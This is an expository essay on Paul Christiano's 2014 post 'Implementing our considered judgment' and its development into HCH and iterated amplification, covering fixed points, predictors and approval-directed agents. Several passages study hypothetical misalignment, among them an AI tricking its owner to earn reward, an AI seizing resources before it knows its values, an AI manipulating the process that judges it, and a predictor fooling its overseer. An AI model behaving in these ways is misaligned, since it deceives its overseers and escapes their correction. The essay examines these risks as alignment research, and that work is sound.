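# Paul Christiano's "Implementing our considered judgment" and its path to iterated amplification

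## Defining a goal by what a person would conclude on reflection

"Implementing our considered judgment" is a 2014 blog post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It sketches how a machine could learn to give the answers a person would reach after long thought and with ideal help, which may differ a good deal from the answers they would give on the spot. Christiano renamed the idea HCH in 2016, and it became the theoretical ideal behind iterated amplification, a method for training AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. He had published a far more extravagant version of the idea in April 2012, and knowing the difficulties with that version makes the 2014 post easier to follow.

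### Why point at a goal instead of stating it

Anyone who builds an AI to pursue a goal has to specify that goal. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, treat this as a hard problem in its own right, because human values are difficult to specify. Suppose a designer tells a system to make people report that they are happy. The system could do this by drugging or threatening them. The designer could prohibit both, but nobody knows how many more prohibitions would be needed. A designer can rewrite a weak system's goal after seeing what goes wrong, but can't do this with a system powerful enough to resist the change.

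The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "indirect normativity" to the approach of defining an AI's goal as whatever people would decide after idealized reflection, rather than as a list of values. The online wiki entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm similarly recommend ideal preference theories, which identify what is good with what people would want if they were well informed and reasoned well.

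An AI with this kind of goal does not know at first what it is supposed to want, but it has a reason to find out. *Superintelligence 21*, a 2015 reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares it to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs. The guide also explains why this might be safer than plain reward. A system rewarded whenever its owner says "friendly" gains by tricking the owner into saying it, but a system that treats the word as evidence about something else gains nothing, because trickery makes the word poor evidence. One reader of the guide doubted that this difference would survive training, because both systems learn from the same labels and the lesson the designer intended cannot be determined from the labels alone.

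Philosophers had a version of this idea before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what humanity would jointly want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish to be. A programmer could not implement either idea as stated. Christiano wanted a definition exact enough to write as code that would output the right value if a computer ran it for an extremely long time.

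### The 2012 formalization

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, builds the definition out of one human brain and one imaginary computer.

Researchers first record high-resolution data, D, about a real person, for instance by neuroimaging. The virtual person, H, is then defined as the simplest program that would produce D. Simplicity is measured by the universal prior, a standard device in the theory of induction, which gives a program of length n bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. The shortest program that reproduces D therefore gets the most weight. The definition can specify this program without anyone having to find it, just as "the 10¹⁰⁰th prime" specifies a number that nobody has computed.

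In a later discussion, Christiano addressed the concern that a model with a small mistake in it would no longer be a person at all. He argued that if small mistakes produce badly wrong behavior, observations of the real person quickly rule out the mistaken models, which makes the right one easier to identify. One supporter of the approach left open the harder question of how to separate the person from everything else that shaped the data. For example, the shortest program that reproduces a brain scan might also describe the scanner and the room.

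The computer, T, is also a mathematical object, such as a Turing machine with an input tape or a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. H in effect sits at a terminal connected to T, types in programs and reads the results. Because T has no limits, H can make copies of themselves, simulate other people, or build a research community and let it work for as long as it likes. However, H might accidentally run a program that never halts, which would hang the terminal and keep H from ever giving an answer. Christiano was willing to cut off ordinary programs after, say, a million years of running time, but he also wanted H to be able to run arbitrarily long computations eventually, and no fixed cut-off allows that.

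When H has finished, H outputs a number. That number is U, and the AI's goal is to make U as large as possible.

This completes the definition of U, but it is not obvious how an AI could affect its value. In Bostrom's version of the scheme, as *Superintelligence 21* summarizes it, the virtual person reports a value function, a rule for scoring possible worlds. Christiano said in discussion that the output would probably be just a number. Unlike a value function, a number does not take a description of the world as input, and the AI cannot physically affect an abstract computation. Christiano answered that H, with unlimited computing power, can simulate a universe like ours, find the AI in it, watch what it does and how it reasons about H, and then choose a high or low number accordingly. An AI that understands this has a reason to behave in ways H would approve of. H could even use the number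 to get the AI to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

This works only if the AI counts that kind of dependence as a reason for acting. Christiano and several of his readers had in mind updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses as though it were deciding what its program does everywhere the program appears, including inside someone else's simulation. One reader described this as a trade between parties who can never meet. The AI has power over our world but cares only about U, while the simulated people control U and care about our world. So the AI makes our world good, and the simulated people raise U in return.

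The AI forms beliefs about U the way people form beliefs about a calculation they cannot finish. It never runs H and T, and could not, because T is infinitely powerful. For example, almost anyone who considers the question will predict that H, after reflection, would condemn torture. An AI that can follow the same reasoning will expect torture to lower U and will avoid it without computing anything about H in detail.

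As far as Christiano knew, this was the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He did not regard it as "an adequate solution to the AI control problem." He told readers of LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, that they would not want to run an AI with these values, but that a goal in this form was at least definite enough to attack.

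### Objections to the person in the box

Readers criticized the proposal's reliance on both the person and the AI. One reader, who liked the approach, asked how anyone could know that the person was wise enough. The reader argued that a village fool given infinite computing power would presumably produce nothing of value, so there must be some threshold of intelligence, which might be higher than that of a reasonably intelligent human. Christiano's reply was mostly about how intelligent the AI has to be. He argued that people can reason about what the process would output, so an AI as smart as people can too, provided it roughly understands the definition. He added that this assumes the process works, and works for the reasons we think it does. He left mostly unanswered whether an ordinary person would reach good values from that starting point.

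Another reader argued that a person locked in a box for a hundred years to settle one moral question might grow resentful, fall ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite, and that a simulation of that person would feel exactly the same. The reader added that entertainment might distract the person from the question or change what they value. Christiano disagreed because the person would control the environment. He thought that among the first things they would do was make it extremely pleasant and create a community to work with.

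Christiano also pointed out that a person who wakes up beside an apparently infinite computer will soon realize that they are in a hypothetical situation, which could change their views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. A reader raised a related problem, noting that simulating all of Earth's history by brute force would create a great deal of suffering, and that a decent person inside the box would refuse to do it. H would then lose one of the main ways of finding our world and judging the AI's conduct in it.

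Total control over one's surroundings also has drawbacks. One commenter described how a person might innocently create a simulated companion to pass the time and end up putting off the problem forever. The same commenter thought the outcome might be chaotic, because early choices about the environment would shape every later one. Critics had made a similar point about coherent extrapolated volition: people's mood when they hear an argument can affect whether they come to trust it, so extrapolation from the same starting point could end in different places. Another commenter wrote that the first person would have to build a society, keep it productive and stop its values from drifting while keeping their own values steady, which is far too much to ask of one individual. Christiano granted that values could change along the way. The critics seem to have the stronger argument on this point,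 because although the community he had in mind helps with loneliness, somebody still has to set it up, and that person starts out alone and with no experience of anything similar.

If the person's considered values turn out to be largely selfish, the simulated people may direct the AI to serve themselves and neglect the biological humans outside the simulation.

Mitchell Porter objected to the whole approach, arguing that Christiano had formalized handing the problem to imaginary researchers and had said nothing about how to extrapolate values. Porter wanted people to work on that directly, by explaining how humans make decisions, applying the standards humans have for their own decision-making, and giving the result to an AI. One reply was that nobody had a workable way to attack the problem directly, while the indirect approach at least offered a place to start. That is a fair defense of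 the proposal as research, but it does little to show that the imaginary researchers would solve a problem that real ones had not.

### Can the AI learn anything from the definition?

The most damaging objection was to an assumption in Christiano's argument about torture, that the AI can carry out any reasoning that people can. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had originated updateless decision theory, tested this assumption by changing the definition slightly. He replaced the brain data D with a cryptographic hash of D, a short string that is easy to compute from the data but infeasible to reverse, and made it long enough that no other data set would plausibly match. He then added an instruction to the definition of H to first recover D from the hash by brute force and then proceed as before. The new definition still picks out the same H and U. People who know where the hash came from can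 still say that U probably disfavors torture, but an AI that has only the formal definition can't conclude this unless it breaks the hash.

Christiano's essay included a fallback for an AI that cannot carry out the reasoning itself. Such an AI could notice that humans are good at predicting other humans, and borrow their models or ask them. Dai rejected this fallback in the same comment as the hash. He argued that borrowing a model of humans requires already having a usable one, and he found it implausible that the AI would have enough computing power for this at the start, even with the brain data in plain form. He also did not see what the AI could usefully ask, or how anyone could answer, when nobody knows how to formalize what "torture" means.

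The hash example shows that an AI can have a perfectly precise definition of U and still learn nothing from it, because what people know about U comes from knowing the definition's history. To use that knowledge, the AI has to work out where its goal came from and treat the answer as evidence about a piece of mathematics. Christiano had doubts about this step. He thought the AI would probably need to assume that its environment is a random draw from something like the universal prior. The AI might not make that assumption, or it might make it, conclude that it is living in a simulation, and start worrying about the motives of whoever runs the simulation. He expected a properly formulated UDT to avoid both problems.

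About ten years later, Christiano proposed a new definition of the same general kind. His basic concern about the old one was Dai's point that it was unclear whether an AI capable of gaining power could reason about such an abstract utility function. A lesser concern was that the scheme depends on hypothetical humans who are very unlike real ones and might reach different conclusions. The new version relies instead on people who live in the real world under an AI's protection, since an AI that seeks power should be able to predict such people anyway.

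An AI might also do harm before it can tell which outcomes rate highly under U. Resources are useful for almost any goal, including working out what one's goal is, so the AI might seize everything within reach before consulting its human-derived values. One participant was less worried about this, arguing that an AI able to see that taking over the world would raise U should also be able to see that it ought to do so without destroying anything. The same participant worried more that, with realistic computing power, the AI would never do anything at all.

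Another problem is that H judges the AI while the AI is trying to influence H's output. The AI might do so by being the kind of system whose existence leads H to settle on something easy to maximize. The obvious safeguard is for H to avoid modeling the AI until H knows how to do so safely, but H must eventually model the AI to reward it for its conduct. In 2013, LessWrong contributor Vladimir Slepnev reported a further argument against the approach, based on the idea that a merely possible agent could blackmail anyone who reasons about it. Christiano agreed that the argument was serious.

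Several of these difficulties depend on the decision theory that the AI starts with, and that choice might also be left to the reflecting person. Christiano leaned toward this view in *Indirect decision theory*. He conceded that understanding decision theory might help explain how goal-directed behavior arises from a system's parts, but was "not yet convinced that we can't delegate decision theory to an AI." One of the LessWrong commenters had argued instead that the person can take time to work out what is valuable, but the AI's way of using the answer has to be right from the start because it governs everything the AI does in the meantime.

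### Nothing to run and nothing to train on

Christiano soon lost interest in the box, writing that other proposals had mostly superseded it and that, realistically, it had never been necessary. He thought the more important part was explicit extrapolation, his term for finding out what a person would decide by looking at what they actually do in favorable conditions.

The 2012 scheme defines U as the result of a process that nobody will carry out, because no scanner could record a brain in enough detail to pin down H and no computer will ever match T. There is therefore no intermediate result to inspect. A machine learning system improves by comparing its guesses with correct answers, but the scheme has only one correct answer, and nobody can ever obtain it. A designer could tell an AI with an excellent estimate of U from one with a terrible estimate only by letting both act and seeing what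 happened. The 2014 post keeps the reflecting person but divides the reflection into questions that a real person can answer and a learning system can practice on.

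## The 2014 post: considered judgment as a fixed point, and how to learn it

*Implementing our considered judgment* begins with a hypothetical function J that returns the right answer to any question. With J, Christiano could build a machine that computes J("What should the machine do?") and then does it. Because nobody can say in general what makes an answer right, he used a substitute he could define, the answer a person would give after a few days of work with the best help Christiano could imagine.

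Christiano's proposed help relies on the way questions depend on each other. The length of a flight depends on the weather, the congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which depends on each of its members. Someone estimating the length of the flight would do better if they already had good answers to these other questions. Christiano therefore gave the person, besides the usual tools of programming, experiment and conversation, an oracle that instantly returns the person's own considered judgment on any other question. That judgment is whatever the person would have answered if they had started from that question, with the same few days and the same oracle.

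### The definition

This sounds circular, and Christiano made it precise by treating it as an equation. Questions and answers are files on a particular computer, each no larger than one gigabyte. J is a function that reads a question file and immediately writes an answer file. The person can call J as often as they like but can't look inside it. R(Q; J) is the file the person writes at the end of the few days, when the question is Q and J is the function they can call. Everything else stays fixed, so the same person lives through the same days in the same surroundings every time, and only Q and J vary. J reflects the person's considered judgment if

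J(Q) = R(Q; J) for every question Q.

A J of this kind is a fixed point, because a person who thinks for days with J's help arrives at the answer J already gave. Christiano called this a reflective equilibrium, borrowing Rawls's term. He also thought of R as a way to improve J, since a person who can call J could always copy its reply and may be able to do better. At a fixed point the improvement has stopped. The answers may be as good as this person can make them, or the person may be unable to see what is wrong with them.

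Unlike the 2012 formalization, the equation has a side that someone can compute. Given any working J, one person with a computer can find R(Q; J) in a few days.

Christiano argues in one sentence that a solution exists, citing Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The theorem applies if J is randomized, so that it has some probability of giving each possible answer to each question. The gigabyte limit makes the number of questions and answers finite, though extremely large, so a finite list of probabilities describes J. A weighted average of two such lists is another such list, so the set of lists is convex. The person can make only so many calls in a few days, so a slight change in J's probabilities changes the probabilities of the person's final answers only slightly. The map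 from J to R is therefore continuous, and some J must satisfy the equation.

Two toy cases, which are not Christiano's, show how much this guarantees. Take a single yes/no question and let p be the probability that J answers yes. Suppose the person asks J that same question and then gives the opposite answer. No definite answer is consistent, because if J always says yes, the person always says no. The equation becomes p = 1 − p, whose only solution is p = 1/2, which is why J has to be randomized.

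*Reflective Oracles* (2015) contains nearly the same case. It studies programs that can query an oracle about the behavior of other programs with access to the same oracle. One program queries the oracle about its own output and then returns the opposite, which is a version of the liar paradox, and a suitable oracle exists even for this program. Christiano's gigabyte limit makes his proof easier than the general one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that a reflective oracle exists for all programs. There are infinitely many of them, so the proof needs an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, a relative of Brouwer's.

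If the person just repeats J's answer, the equation is p = p, and every value of p solves it. J can answer yes always, never, or three times in ten, and the person will agree with it in each case. A more careful person might ask J three times, getting a fresh random reply each time, and go with the majority. That leaves three solutions, p = 0, p = 1/2 and p = 1, so a J that is always wrong still passes the check, as does one that is always right. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some J agrees with the person, but whether its answers are good depends on how the person answers.

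### Strategies that work

Christiano was optimistic because he thought there was at least one good strategy for using J and that people could find it. His clearest example is chess. Suppose the person is asked whether white can win from a position with white to move. They list white's legal moves and ask J whether white wins from each resulting position. If J answers yes for any of them, the person answers yes. When it is black's move, the person answers yes only if J answers yes for every position black can move to. If the position is already checkmate, the person answers without asking J.

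By induction, all the answers are then correct. The person can see the right answer at checkmate, the answers one move earlier depend only on those, and so on back to the opening. The person never does more than a few minutes of simple work on any one question, although the full game tree is far too large for anyone to search.

This depends on the chain of questions ending. Chess positions can repeat, and if position A depends on B while B depends on A, "white wins" is a consistent answer for both and so is "white does not win". Christiano noted that a person who overlooked such loops could assign a drawn position any value. He thought the problem was easy to avoid. One way would be to include a move count in each question and declare a draw at some limit, so that every question leads only to questions nearer the end. Such a set of questions is called well-founded. If the person answers each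 of them by a definite rule, the equation has exactly one solution.

The same trick handles long computations. To find the result of a computation C that fits in a gigabyte of memory, the person advances it by one step to C′ and asks J for the result of C′. This works if C halts. If C never halts, it must eventually return to an earlier state, because a gigabyte of memory has finitely many states, and then the questions form a loop again.

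Most questions don't divide as neatly as chess. For a question like how best to get to the moon, Christiano proposed brute-force search. The person splits the possible proposals into two groups, asks J for the best proposal in each, and compares the two. They can split the proposals arbitrarily, such as by first letter, or sensibly, such as by energy source. Either way, finding the best proposal reduces to telling which of two proposals is better. The person can also search over methods, asking J which approach to a question is most promising, how to weigh the evidence, or which considerations they have overlooked. Christiano expected that with these techniques his considered judgment about physics would be at least as good as contemporary physics and would anticipate many future intellectual developments.

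He described one more form of search as dangerous. After finding a best guess, the person asks J the original question again and switches to J's answer if it looks better. Suppose the person has a one-in-a-billion chance, ε, of finding the best proposal unaided, and let p be the probability that J returns it. Then p = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the only solution is p = 1, so J always returns a proposal that the person would almost never find alone. But the same algebra applies to a proposal that merely looks best. If a terrible proposal is persuasive enough to win every comparison and has any chance of turning up, J will always return it at the fixed point.

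Christiano's defense against such errors was to use J for checking too. Before each step, the person can ask J whether the step might introduce a mistake and how to reduce the risk. They can also repeat a comparison in several ways, ask whether reading a particular answer would mislead them, and divide the work into very small pieces. These checks would catch many ordinary slips, but they rely on the same J whose answers are in doubt. As the majority vote shows, a J that is consistently wrong can pass them.

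### The four-year-old and the virus

Christiano raised two serious doubts about his own definition. The first is that the person may not be able to use the oracle well. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction, because a child does not know what to ask the oracle or what to do with its replies. An adult with only a few seconds per question would do much the same. To a wiser being, even an adult with a few days might seem as limited as the four-year-old.

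Readers of the 2012 essay had made a similar objection with their village fool. Christiano answered in 2014 that competent adults may have crossed a threshold, which he called universality. They know to ask "How should I approach this question?", and they have time to use the answer. The threshold is easy to see in chess, where a four-year-old with the oracle would still play terribly but an adult would probably play perfectly. The example may not carry over to political economy, where no rule settles who is right and the person has to judge when an argument is finished. Christiano claimed only "a good chance" of universality, and he thought that even without it, our considered judgment would probably be much wiser than we are.

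The other doubt is about J. Some answer V might cause anyone who reads it to give V as their own answer, whatever the question was. If J returned V to every question, the person would read V and write V, and the equation would hold. Christiano called such an answer a virus. He considered this extreme case unlikely, because people can answer some questions without consulting J and there may be no text that affects readers this way. He worried more about milder cases. Brute-force searches and circular questions could turn up answers with surprising effects, and harmful answers could spread from question to question without being copied exactly.

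Christiano compared the situation to computing on unreliable hardware, which works only if the error-correcting step removes more errors than it adds. His intuition was that a careful person could meet this condition, since they can scrutinize their own reasoning in as much detail as they like, but he offered no proof. If they could not, he would fall back on well-founded sets of questions, which exclude the circular searches and so lose their power.

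Slepnev returned to the problem in 2018, in the comments under a repost of Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which gives the idea its later name. He pointed out that the process probably has many fixed points, including strange ones such as a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into repeating it, or a fixed belief that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. He also asked whether a practical approximation would reach the right one. Christiano agreed that specifying the person does not specify the answers unless the questions are well-founded. He wrote that if a bad solution exists, "you need to do work to rule it out", and that he would not count on a method finding the good one by itself.

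In the same discussion, Richard Kennaway asked how the process could ever end, since if a person passes the question on to a copy, the copy will pass it on too. Vaniver replied that this strategy fails but others succeed. The person can answer simple questions, divide harder ones, and attach to each subquestion a record of the questions that led to it, so that a later copy can spot a loop. Kennaway argued that if every subquestion has to be smaller than its parent, the machine only gives the answer the unaided person would have reached, but faster. That may be true, but on a problem like chess, the unaided person would need longer than the universe has existed.

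Some questions can't be answered however well the person reasons. A few days of thought won't reveal exactly how much Mars weighs if the necessary measurements don't exist. Christiano did not consider this a flaw in the definition. If a machine asks what to do and lacks a fact, the answer should be to run an experiment, which would be the right advice under any definition.

### Learning the answers from a predictor

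To turn the definition into a program, Christiano assumed that he had an extremely good prediction algorithm, Predict. It takes a sequence of observations and guesses the next one, choosing at random according to how likely each possibility is. He also assumed that Predict can make reasonable predictions about itself. If it had to predict what Predict won't predict, it would spread its guesses evenly, just as the contrary person forces J to p = 1/2.

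The program keeps a log L, which is a list of questions and their answers. To answer a question Q, it imagines adding Q to the end of the log and predicts what comes next, so J(Q) = Predict(L + Q). When a user asks a question Q₀, the program makes this one prediction 99% of the time and does nothing else. The other 1% of the time, it collects training data:

1. Compute J(Q₀).
2. Generate a random question Q.
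3. Have the person spend a few days answering Q, with J available, to obtain R(Q; J). The log does not change during this time.
4. Add Q and R(Q; J) to the log.

In this log, each question is followed by the person's answer to it, given with J's help. A perfect predictor will therefore predict exactly that answer, so J(Q) = R(Q; J). This satisfies the equation from the definition without anyone having to solve it. The person also never works through the tree of subquestions, because each call to J takes a single prediction.

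A companion post, *Human in counterfactual loop*, explains why it is enough to consult the person rarely. Christiano describes a machine that flips a biased coin before each decision and consults a human only on heads, perhaps once in 100,000 times. Whichever way the coin lands, the machine acts on its prediction of what the human would say if consulted. The human can spend hours on a decision that the machine made in seconds, and one human can oversee many machines. The predictor must not be able to foresee the coin flip, so that heads is always possible and what the human would say if consulted is an ordinary prediction, which the occasional real consultation can test. Christiano thought the human could not be removed altogether, partly because the predictor needs data and partly because an overseer who steps in once a century may forget what the job is.

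The first version of the program works if Predict is perfect, but it can fail completely if Predict is only very accurate. A random question is a random file, and nearly all random files are gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of questions and still be wrong about every question that makes sense. The person poses a similar problem. Someone who flips 100,000 coins and gets a sensible question about scientific method will suspect that something odd is going on, and nobody can test how they would behave, because this will never happen. Christiano connected this problem with Dai and Slepnev's objections to his earlier definition.

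His repair was to train the program on the kinds of questions that J actually has to answer. In the second version, every log entry starts with a marker. A 0 means that a question and its answer follow, and a 1 means that only a question follows, which Predict has to guess. The program now answers questions by computing J(Q) = Predict(L + [0] + Q), and the 1% procedure becomes:

1. Compute J(Q₀).
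2. Draw a training question Q from Predict(L + [1]).
3. Have the person answer Q with J available, to obtain R(Q; J).
4. Pick at random one question, Q*, that J answered in step 1 or step 3. With probability 1/2, add [0], Q and R(Q; J) to the log. Otherwise, add [1] and Q*.

The entries marked 1 are a running sample of the questions people put to J, including both users' questions and those the person asks while answering. Predict learns the pattern of these questions, and step 2 uses it to generate similar ones. In the chess case, a user's question about the opening position adds that kind of question to the log. When such a question comes up in training, the person asks J about the positions one move later. Some of those questions also enter the log, so training gradually reaches positions further down the game tree. If Predict is accurate, the training questions have the same distribution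 as the questions put to J.

This removes the gibberish, but J can still fail on a rare, important question, because matching the two distributions controls only J's average error rate. The repair also doesn't address which fixed point J reaches. If the person repeats J's answer, the log records whatever Predict guessed as the correct answer, and the guess then matches the training data.

### Weaker predictors

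Christiano concluded that, with a sufficiently powerful predictor and a definition we trust, a machine that asks J what to do would be "almost as good as a machine that acts optimally." A machine more productive than any group of humans would be enough, because people could ask it to design a better successor. He admitted that his starting assumption about prediction was strong, but said he was optimistic about getting reasonable behavior from predictors well below human level, although this would take many new ideas.

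He supplied some of them in a follow-up post, *Automated assistants*, which recasts the program as an assistant that carries out spoken commands. He concedes there that the original proposal demands far too much of the predictor. For example, the predictor might have to predict the design a person would eventually produce for a machine, given only a description of what the machine should do. To do that, it would need to plan and manage its own computation, which would make it a resourceful agent with the same control problems that the scheme was meant to avoid.

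One of his remedies was to have the predictor learn single steps instead of finished answers. If the question is whether it will rain tomorrow, the predictor first predicts that the user would check their location. Given the coordinates, it predicts that they would look up a forecast, and then that they would read off the probability. Each step is simple enough for existing technology to learn. The user can make the steps even smaller by writing out work they would normally do mentally. It is hard to learn to answer "Is 3 × 8 greater than 5 × 5?" directly, but easy to learn to ask "What is 3 × 8?" first. The drawback is that a predictor more capable than the user must still work through the user's small steps.

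To get around this, Christiano suggested making prediction a task for the assistant. The assistant executes a new command, "Predict how the user would implement Q", using whatever strategies the user would recommend for making such predictions, instead of directly guessing how the user would carry out Q. It can then learn shortcuts and when they are safe. The regress has to end at some point in a plain call to the predictor, and Christiano left open how to decide when.

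He was also unsure how to train the predictor at the bottom. A weak predictor trained to imitate the user may make reasonable guesses that would be terrible to act on, so it would be safer to train it to produce responses the user rates highly. But a strong predictor trained this way may find responses that fool the user. Real predictors will be strong in some ways and weak in others, and Christiano wrote that he did not know how to get the benefits of both methods. He still thought that most of the ingredients were already within reach, and that experimenters could try out the rest by using a human's guesses instead of the predictor's.

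## From considered judgment to HCH and iterated amplification

The predictor in Christiano's 2014 program needed to be strong from the start, because it had to guess what a person would write after days of work. Over the next four years, he looked for ways to begin with a weak system and use it to help train stronger ones. His series *Iterated Amplification* puts the resulting posts in logical order: agents that act on approval, a way to bootstrap them, HCH, and then the training scheme. In the introduction, he wrote that the intuitions behind the scheme "may be more important than the scheme itself."

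### Rating actions instead of writing answers

In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano describes an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The 2014 machine also deferred to a person's considered view, but that person had to come up with the answer, while an overseer only has to judge the options.

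The agent acts only on what looks good to both it and its overseer, so the less able of the two limits the quality of its decisions. In chess, it would make the moves that its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano thought this limit was less restrictive than it sounds. Most of the ratings are hypothetical, so the overseer can "think" about each decision for much longer than would be practical. The overseer can also rate very small decisions, such as which part of the game tree to explore next. If an agent makes billions of these decisions a second and each one reflects hours of hypothetical thought, the system could be much smarter than the overseer.

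The overseer has to choose the ratings carefully. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent drives. Christiano's remedy was to penalize a disaster heavily and excess caution only a little. For example, if the overseer would give waiting 0.995 even when the bridge is sound, the agent waits.

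Christiano expected mistakes in the setup to do limited damage. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will be half-hearted too and somebody will soon notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. He also shortened the reflection. He worried that the outlandish process in his 2012 proposal might change what the person cared about, and thought that a few hours at a desk under normal conditions would be much less risky.

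An agent that maximizes its ratings may still find actions that the overseer rates highly by mistake. Christiano hoped to prevent this by making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. The agent would perform a calculation because the overseer would approve of performing it, so it would not search for errors to exploit. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent with no internal goals of its own.

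This approach works best with a very smart overseer, and *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, a companion essay on Arbital, explains how to get one. A weak agent that takes long enough over each rating can supervise a somewhat more capable agent, which can then supervise an even more capable one in the same way. In practice, the overseer consults the agent while rating the agent's actions. The overseer could also rate this advice, again with the agent's help, and so on without end. As in 2014, nobody has to work through this regress, because the overseer gives only some of the ratings and the program predicts the rest. The agent is not much help at first, but the ratings it learns from get better as it improves.

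### HCH

Christiano gave the idea its lasting name, HCH, on 29 January 2016, in *Humans Consulting HCH*. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested using a recursive acronym. In the post, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

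*Epistemology of HCH* (Shimi, 2021) traces HCH to "Implementing our considered judgment", which was Christiano's first post on the topic as far as Shimi knew. In the 2014 post's notation, Hugh's machine is a function J with J(Q) = R(Q; J), so HCH inherits the problem that more than one J can satisfy the equation. The definition of HCH leaves out the earlier post's gigabyte files and few days of work. Rafael Harth later pointed out that this makes HCH a family of schemes, one for each choice of human and thinking time.

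Nobody can build a perfect imitation, so Christiano also defined versions that a real system could implement:

- HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm, P. Its answer is whatever P expects a human to say when that human has HCHᴾ available as a tool.
- max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, A, which learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. The reward is the rating given by a human who can ask max-HCHᴬ for help.
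- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ works like HCHᴾ, but with a prediction market in place of the algorithm.

HCHᴾ is a one-line version of the 2014 program, and max-HCHᴬ closely resembles approval-directed bootstrapping. Christiano stressed that HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH. HCH is an ideal process that never happens, so it provides no training data. HCHᴾ predicts a real person using an imperfect tool, and the program can check that prediction by asking the person. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general but to be easier to build.

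None of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano didn't know whether they could be equally capable, but his intuition was that max-HCHᴬ probably could and the other two probably couldn't. He gave no reason, but a plausible one is that a predictor may know things no human would write down, and an accurate prediction of the human leaves them out. A system that maximizes a human's evaluation can give any answer the human can recognize as good. Christiano also saw a tension between capability and safety, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect the human's interests.

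People have since used HCH in several ways, and Shimi argues that they talk past each other when they mix these up. The first is as a philosophical abstraction, which we can check against our intuitions about enlightened judgment. It might not match them, because an altruistic Hugh might ignore the question and write down something more important, such as a cure for a type of cancer, and then HCH isn't really answering questions. The second is as an intermediary alignment scheme. HCH isn't a training method, but it gives a builder more to work with than coherent extrapolated volition does, and researchers can study how closely a program could approximate it and what that would require. The third is as a model of computation, with a Turing machine or an oracle in place of the human, where researchers study which problems HCH can solve. Christiano's 2014 post had combined all three. The four-year-old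 was a test of intuition, the log of questions and answers was a way to approximate the ideal, and the chess argument was a small theorem about computation.

### A billion days of work

When Christiano reposted the definition in 2018, Slepnev wrote that he had trouble forming any intuition about HCH without limits on its resources. He proposed giving each person one day to think and up to ten queries to the next level, with ten levels in total, and asked what was the hardest problem this arrangement could solve.

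The tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 people, who at one day each do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was "in the ballpark" of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also use pointers (references to material stored elsewhere). He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Slepnev replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree, and the exchange ends there.

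Slepnev's doubt seems justified. Three million years is far more than anyone needs to learn general relativity, and probably enough to discover it, but no one in the tree has more than a day. Nine-tenths of the people are on the bottom level and can't consult anyone. Whatever a person learns has to fit into a written answer, which someone else must absorb in a day along with nine other answers.

Christiano later defined a stronger version of HCH in which the copies can also communicate directly and share a memory. Alex Zhu (2018) explains in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* that Christiano came to usually mean this "strong HCH" when he referred to HCH. A person who doesn't know calculus could then work on a rocket by adding to stored knowledge that no single worker understands, much as an ant works on a colony. Zhu admitted being somewhat confused about how this would work in detail.

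Zhu also estimated how much reflection a hard problem might take. Zhu assumed that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ multiplies the time by 100. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. A tree with 13 levels instead of ten would provide enough working time. But Zhu's calculation assumes a person who reflects continuously and remembers the results, while each person in the tree starts the day with only their existing knowledge and what the question contains.

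### From the tree to a training loop

Nobody can employ a billion people to answer one question, but a learning system may be able to approximate the result one level at a time. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017), Christiano described a working example of this kind of training in AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. He explained that the program learns to predict which move it will eventually choose and which player will win. It uses these predictions to guide 1,600 steps of search, which find a better move than the predictions alone would. It then trains the predictor on the results of the search. A better predictor makes the search stronger, so the predictor always has something better to learn from.

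Training of this kind converges toward a fixed point, where searching no longer improves on the prediction. In 2014, Christiano had likewise treated R as a way to improve J. He now proposed to replace the search with thinking longer, for instance by using a question-answering system several times to break up a question and answer the parts. The slow, improved process is the amplification, and training a fast model to reproduce its answers is the distillation. Unlike most questions, a game of Go eventually has a winner, which keeps the predictions tied to reality. One participant in the discussion agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded and more likely to be stable, and said that this was part of the motivation for running experiments.

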